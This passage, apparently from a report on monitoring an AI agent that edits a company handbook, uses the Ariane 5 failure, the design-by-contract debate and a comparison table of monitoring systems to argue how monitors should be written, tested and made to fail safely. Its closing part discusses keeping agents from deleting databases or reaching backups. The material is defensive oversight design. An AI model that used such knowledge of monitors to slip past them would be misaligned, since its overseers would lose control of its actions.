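The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on June 4, 1996, shows how the response to an error can do more harm than the error. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5: Flight 501 Failure* (Lions and colleagues, 1996), traced the loss to the rocket's two guidance computers, which ran identical software reused from Ariane 4. One routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can hold values up to 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and about 37 seconds after ignition the number exceeded that limit.

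The computer detected the error, recorded the failure and shut down, as its specification required. The specification assumed that an error meant a random hardware fault and that the backup would be healthy. But the backup had failed a fraction of a second earlier, for the same reason. The main flight computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket veered, began to break up and destroyed itself.

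The routine that failed served no purpose after liftoff. Engineers had kept it running for the first part of the flight because that had been useful on Ariane 4. They had also left the conversion unprotected, partly to limit processor load and partly because analysis of Ariane 4's flight path showed that the number could not grow too large. The board concluded that the computers should have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's attitude.

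Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract: The Lessons of Ariane*, blamed the Ariane 5 failure on reusing code without a contract. The old code assumed that a number would stay within a limit, and they argued that a precondition next to the routine should have stated this. Engineers reusing the code could then have checked the condition against the new rocket, and tests with the precondition switched on could have exposed the violation. Jézéquel and Meyer argue for contracts in design and testing. Another check in flight would only have detected an error that the computer had already detected.

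Garlington (1998) disputed this in *Critique of "Put it in the contract: The lessons of Ariane"*. He pointed out that the requirements for the guidance system did not include Ariane 5's flight path, so a reviewer could have read the precondition without realizing that the new rocket would break it. Tests with a realistic flight path would have revealed the overflow with or without a contract. Leaving the check on in flight would have used scarce processor time and still required someone to choose the right response.

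Garlington's objection explains this accident well, because the missing information was about the rocket and not the code. Jézéquel and Meyer's advice is still sound because a written limit at least gives a reviewer something to ask about. The more direct lessons for an edit monitor concern what happens after it detects a problem. If the program that checks headings crashes on an unfamiliar file format, it should hold that edit and leave the rest of the system running. Its error message should go through a separate channel so that no other program can mistake it for text to save. A second agent running the same model is a weak backup for the first, as the identical guidance computer was.

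### How the cases compare

| | Who writes the rules | Trial before they act | Retirement | Running cost | Safe fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wikipedia's filters** | Trusted volunteers, at anyone's suggestion | Log-only period | Managers disable or delete old filters | A shared limit on conditions | The previous version |
| **Deequ and Google's system** | Teams that own the data, with help from suggested rules | Engineers review suggested rules | Teams revise rules as the data changes | Computation on every batch | Withholding the new batch |
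| **Log checks at AWS** | Engineers who design the service | Tools test the specification on the design | Engineers revise it with the design | Separate processing of logs | None, because the event is over |
| **Copilot and Simplex** | Flight and control engineers | Analysis, simulation and test flights | Engineers change rules in a new software release | Fixed limits on time and memory | In Simplex, a simpler controller |

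In all four cases, the people who write or approve the rules know the system being protected. In the Java study, researchers wrote the rules from documentation, and most of the alarms were false. This is a reason to have the managers who own each chapter of the handbook supply its rules, and to have a programmer or a model turn them into code.

Wikipedia and flight engineers test their monitors differently because mistakes do different amounts of harm. Wikipedia can test a filter on live traffic, since logging a match harms nobody and volunteers catch what gets through. Flight engineers have to do most of their testing before takeoff. A monitor for an AI agent's text edits is closer to a Wikipedia filter, but one for commands that delete a database is closer to a flight monitor. A log-only month is therefore sensible for a new limit on length, but not for the rule that keeps an agent away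 from the backups.
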